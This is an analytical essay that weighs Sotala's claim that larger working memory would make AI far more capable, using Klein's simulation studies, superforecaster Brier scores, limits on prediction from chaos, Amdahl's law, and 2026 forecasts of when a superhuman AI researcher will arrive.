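A mental simulation is an imagined sequence of events. A firefighter might picture attaching a rescue harness to different parts of someone's body, and judge whether each option would put dangerous force on the person. According to the psychologist Gary Klein, such simulations tend to involve no more than about three causal factors and six transitions between states. Three factors and an outcome make four variables, which fits Halford's limit. But Klein only speculated that working memory is the reason, and the cases that Sotala takes from Klein's work support an explanation based on knowledge at least as well.

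In one case, a professor used inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange to predict fairly accurately how Poland's economy would respond to the change from socialism to a market economy. Less sophisticated experts named only inflation and unemployment, built no simulation and mostly followed their ideology. They surely could have kept a third factor in mind, but didn't know which one to add. The professor's mistake was to expect the government to close unproductive plants as ruthlessly as it had promised. Sotala suggests that adding the government's caution as a fourth factor might make the next simulation considerably more accurate. That may be right, but the professor learned about this factor from the outcome, and a larger working memory would not have revealed it in advance.

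Experts often don't need a simulation. Klein describes a fire lieutenant who noticed that water had little effect on a kitchen fire, the room was too hot and the fire was too quiet. The lieutenant ordered the crew out, and the floor then collapsed into a burning basement that none of them had known about. Those three cues were enough for someone who knew how kitchen fires normally behave. Sotala accepts that using more data than a correct decision requires has no advantage, but expects AI systems to find useful cues that people miss.

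Klein's figures also describe people working in their heads. People already build and use computer models, which Sotala notes can have tens of thousands of variables. An AI system's advantage over a person with a computer would be its ability to combine models from different fields to answer a new question. Sotala expects this to take much more memory and computing power than today's simulations.

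### A larger memory takes more than hardware

Bostrom thinks better hardware will clearly make larger working memories possible. But if the limit lies in how a network sorts information rather than in RAM, as Sotala thinks likely, enlarging working memory is a software problem. Sotala expects mathematical research to solve such problems, and suggests that AI systems with superhuman mathematical ability might do the research. AI systems have improved so much at mathematics since 2017 that this level of ability looks much easier to reach than it did. But if such systems did the research, the larger memory would result from superhuman ability rather than originally cause it.

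Grasping relationships immediately could also take a lot of computation. If a mind automatically tries every combination of the items it holds, the computation required rises steeply with each added item, as it does with Halford's tensors. A system can avoid this by examining only some combinations, but then it needs a good way to choose them, and it no longer grasps everything at once as Bostrom imagined.

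### What made the superforecasters better?

Sotala cites the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting contest run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and others, as evidence that considering a few more factors brings large gains. Participants estimated the probability of events such as Greece remaining in the EU until June 2012. The best, called superforecasters, had no special expertise in most of the subjects.

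The project measured accuracy with the Brier score. If a forecaster gives probability p to the outcome that actually happens, the score on a yes-or-no question is

B = 2(1 − p)²

A perfect forecast scores 0 and a forecast of 50 per cent scores 0.5. The last column below shows the probability a forecaster would have to assign to the right answer every time to get each average score.

| | Brier score | Equivalent probability |
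|---|---|---|
| Always saying 50 per cent | 0.50 | 50% |
| Other forecasters, end of first year | 0.37 | 57% |
| Superforecasters, end of first year | 0.25 | 65% |
| Superforecasters, end of second year | 0.07 | 81% |

Superforecasters were also more accurate about events 300 days away than the other forecasters were about events 100 days away. Some superforecasters spent only a few hours a day on a large number of questions, so Sotala infers that they probably did not consider vastly more factors than the others. Sotala concludes that considering slightly more factors can improve forecasts considerably, and that moderately larger simulations might therefore bring drastic gains.

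The same facts fit the opposite conclusion equally well. If superforecasters considered about as many factors as everyone else, the number of factors can't explain why they did better. Suppose the tripled forecasting range counts as tripled performance. If superforecasters used 20 per cent more factors, E is ln 3 ÷ ln 1.2, or about 6, far above the value of 1 for a proportional gain. If they used the same number, capacity didn't change, and E is undefined because the formula divides by ln 1, which is zero. Deciding between these cases would require a count of the factors behind each forecast, and Sotala cites none.

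The improvement in the second year supports the second explanation. The superforecasters' average score fell by 72 per cent in a year (lower is better), and nothing suggests that their working memories grew. Practice, feedback, teamwork or easier questions are more likely reasons.

Superforecasters' methods also put little strain on working memory. One forecasting question was whether investigators would find polonium, a sign of poisoning, in the remains of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat. The superforecaster Bill Flack first checked whether polonium could survive in a body for years. He then listed ways it could have got there: Israel might have poisoned Arafat, a Palestinian enemy might have done so, or someone might have contaminated the body later to frame Israel. Next, he considered what each possibility required, such as Israel having access to polonium. This is segmentation in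 Halford's sense, and it lets a forecaster consider a dozen possibilities while thinking about no more than two or three at a time.

The final judgement is harder to divide. Another superforecaster, asked whether Saudi Arabia would agree to cut oil production in 2014, weighed the country's financial reserves, its need for social spending and the possible futility of trying to control prices, then concluded that the answer "felt no-ish, 80%". Sotala infers from this that even superforecasters can't build a full simulation in which all the factors influence one another by explicit rules. A mind that could relate more factors at once might be able to build one, but it would also have to know the rules, and there are too few past decisions about oil production to learn how every group of factors interacts.

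Sotala also argues from the precision of superforecasters' estimates. Superforecasters distinguished between 3 and 4 per cent, for instance, and their accuracy fell if their estimates were rounded to the nearest 5 per cent. If that precision came from weighing many considerations, weighing more might improve it further. But the possible gain is tiny, because rounding moves an estimate by at most 2.5 percentage points. Even if the original probability was exactly right, this worsens the expected Brier score by at most 2 × 0.025², or 0.00125, less than 2 per cent of the superforecasters' score of 0.07.

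Sotala also expects a larger working memory to speed up learning, because a learner could take in more complex wholes without being overloaded. One piece of evidence is that children learn a musical instrument faster if they already play another, perhaps because reading notation has become automatic and leaves working memory free for the new instrument. This shows that overload can slow learning, but these children avoided it through earlier practice, much as chess masters do. The Mainz school trial better supports the idea that capacity helps people learn, because gains in reasoning did not appear until months after the gains in memory.

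### Several streams of attention

Sotala illustrates parallel thought with LIDA, a computer model of the mind in which small programs form coalitions that compete for attention. One coalition might direct the system toward Saudi Arabia's finances and another toward the influences on oil prices. Normally one coalition wins and determines what the whole system does. Sotala proposes letting every coalition above some threshold start its own stream of thought, with its own workspace. The streams would add their findings to a shared memory, and a supervising stream would monitor their progress and divide resources among them. A human forecaster who investigates a side question has to remember the main one and judge when to stop, but the supervising stream could do both throughout.

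Sotala cites the contest's teams, whose members shared information, as evidence that giving one forecaster more capacity would help. Teams scored 0.05 to 0.10 Brier points better than individuals with comparable training at the end of the first year, and 0.02 to 0.08 better at the end of the second. The first-year advantage was large compared with the 0.12 points by which superforecasters beat the others that year. But team members can also correct one another's mistakes and motivate each other, and averaging several estimates cancels some errors even if nobody shares information. The comparison therefore supports using more forecasters, but it is only weak evidence for giving one forecaster more capacity.

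Sotala thinks AI systems could gain more than human teams, whose members each had to read much of the same material and could share knowledge only as fast as they could write and read. Developers have since built systems that look much like this proposal, including the groups of agents that OpenAI used on the Navier–Stokes problem. These agents still communicate in written messages, though they read and write far faster than people. Something still has to combine the evidence from all the streams, so adding more streams doesn't remove the difficulty behind "no-ish, 80%".

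### Limits to prediction

Some things are hard to predict no matter how much a reasoner can hold in mind or relate. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, consider a mind with unlimited memory and computing power that still obeys the laws of physics. Many systems are chaotic, meaning that small errors in one's knowledge of them grow exponentially. Detailed weather simulations are useful for several days, but after about ten they predict worse than historical averages for the same place. Quantum effects guarantee some initial error, which no amount of intelligence can remove.

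A simple calculation shows how this affects the returns to better information. If an initial error e doubles every D days, and a forecast stops being useful when the error reaches L, the forecast lasts for

T = D log₂(L/e)

days. Suppose for illustration that D is two days and T is ten. Measuring everything ten times as accurately would extend the forecast to about 16.6 days, an E of 0.22, and measuring it a hundred times as accurately would extend it to about 23. A larger working memory wouldn't achieve even this unless it somehow produced more accurate measurements.

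Sotala acknowledges these limits but thinks people may be far from reaching them. Superforecasters can predict further ahead than ordinary forecasters, so ordinary forecasters had not reached the limits. A field can also become more predictable as knowledge improves, as weather forecasting did when meteorological theory replaced guesswork. And people who fail to foresee an event can still predict what will follow it. Superforecasters have shown no ability to predict shocks such as the attacks of 11 September 2001, but once the attacks had happened, it was much easier to predict whether the United States would threaten military action.

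These replies show that there is room for improvement but don't show how much. Forecasts of political events are reasonably accurate up to about a year ahead and approach chance at three to five years. To forecast ten times as far ahead as the superforecasters' 300 days, a system would have to predict events more than eight years away. Sotala's early draft suggested that the limits of prediction hardly constrain AI in practice. The published paper more cautiously says that AI could improve substantially on human intelligence despite those limits.

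Heninger and Johnson also note that the statistics of a chaotic system are sometimes predictable even when its exact behaviour is not, and that a superintelligence might find patterns people have missed. Their objection from chaos applies mainly to prediction. It doesn't limit mathematics or most programming, because whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on tiny measurement errors.

### How much faster could the whole become?

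Bostrom's suggestion is that a larger memory would replace slow calculation with immediate understanding. If people can already reach the same answer slowly, the benefit is speed, and a simple illustration shows how large it might be. Suppose working memory limits a share f of the work on a problem, and a larger memory makes that part s times faster. The rest takes as long as before, so the whole becomes

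1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f/s)

times faster. Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. The values of f below are invented, because nobody has measured this share for any important kind of work.

| Share of the work that memory limits | Whole, if that part is 10 times faster | Whole, if that part takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times faster | 1.1 times faster |
| 50% | 1.8 times faster | 2 times faster |
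| 90% | 5.3 times faster | 10 times faster |

A scientist who spends half their time running experiments could therefore work at most twice as fast, however large their working memory became. Speeding up one part of the work never speeds up the whole by a larger factor. If ten times the capacity makes the memory-limited part ten times faster, E is 0.26 when that part is half the work and 0.72 when it is 90 per cent. This mechanism therefore can't produce drastic gains from moderate increases in capacity.

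The formula fails for problems with a threshold, because it applies only when the solver would eventually finish without a larger memory. Someone below the threshold never finishes, so the time saved has no limit. The formula also holds only if the method stays the same, but a mind that could see a whole pattern at once might skip other parts of the work, such as experiments it no longer needs. Whether the gains would be as drastic as Sotala expects therefore depends on how many important problems have thresholds that people can't get past with notes, computers and colleagues.

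### What the 2026 forecasts extrapolate

Recent forecasts of superhuman AI mostly use a different kind of argument. For example, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, bases its dates on measurements of AI progress. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (August 2026) considered three measurements: the length of the programming tasks that models can complete, how much AI speeds up software engineers at leading companies, and AI companies' revenue.

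In November the group sharply shortened its forecasts, mainly because a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, attribute a 1.7-fold acceleration to AI itself. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. AI reaches this level roughly when a company would prefer AI researchers alone to a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The table gives the dates from several of their methods. Research taste is, broadly, skill at choosing which research to pursue.

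| What the method extends into the future | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Recent progress in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Staff reports of how much AI increases their output | Mid-2028 |
| The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| The growing speed-up from each point of progress on a general capability index | July or December 2027 |
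| Runs of the group's own model that match the 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |

None of these methods uses working memory or context length as an input. They also aren't independent, since several rely on the same METR report or on figures from the same company. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), many other people reconsidered their forecasts because of the METR report. METR itself would not have been surprised by any acceleration between 1.3-fold and threefold.

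The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) also argues from measured progress in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. He cites the METR report and AI's rapid advance in mathematics, and expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. The essay comes closest to the memory argument when it credits AI with a "superhuman capacity to connect ideas" from neighbouring fields. But this ability depends heavily on what a model learned in training, which resembles a person's long-term knowledge more than their working memory. Patel also recalls asking two years earlier why models couldn't use their vast knowledge to make such connections. Some models already had context windows of hundreds of thousands of tokens by then, so neither knowledge nor a long context window was enough.

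In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) says the main weakness of current models is that they lack basic learning abilities that people have, such as quickly mastering an unfamiliar video game. The other weaknesses Patel identifies aren't about capacity either. Patel also describes a study of progress from 2019 to 2026 in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The study found that better data explained more of the progress than better architectures did. If that continues, better training text may matter more than a new kind of attention that relates more positions at once.

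Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects slower change. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil puts the chance of AI surpassing every human expert before 2029 at about 20 per cent, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts it above 50. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Their main disagreement is about a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems keep finding ways to do better research with the same computer chips, and each improvement helps them find the next. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to make such a long chain of improvements likely. Lambert is sceptical for another reason, and in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (Lambert, 2026) expects models to become superhuman engineers without becoming dramatically different in nature.

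If researchers showed that working memory contributes little to problem-solving, these dates would hardly change. The measurements already include any gains from longer context windows, so adding a separate allowance for memory would count them twice. The finding would matter more for forecasts of what happens after AI matches the best experts, because it would remove one reason to expect AI to understand things no person could.

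The opposite finding could matter sooner, but only if models have yet to gain much of the benefit. Suppose a change to attention needed little extra computation and let models relate many more things in one step, and their problem-solving improved at least in proportion. Progress could then be faster than the trends that the AI Futures Project extends. The change would also be an example of the improvement on fixed hardware that Kokotajlo expects and Erdil doubts. If relating more things at once instead required a steep increase in computation, as three-way attention does without shortcuts, the gains would have to wait for more chips, which would fit Erdil's slower forecast better.
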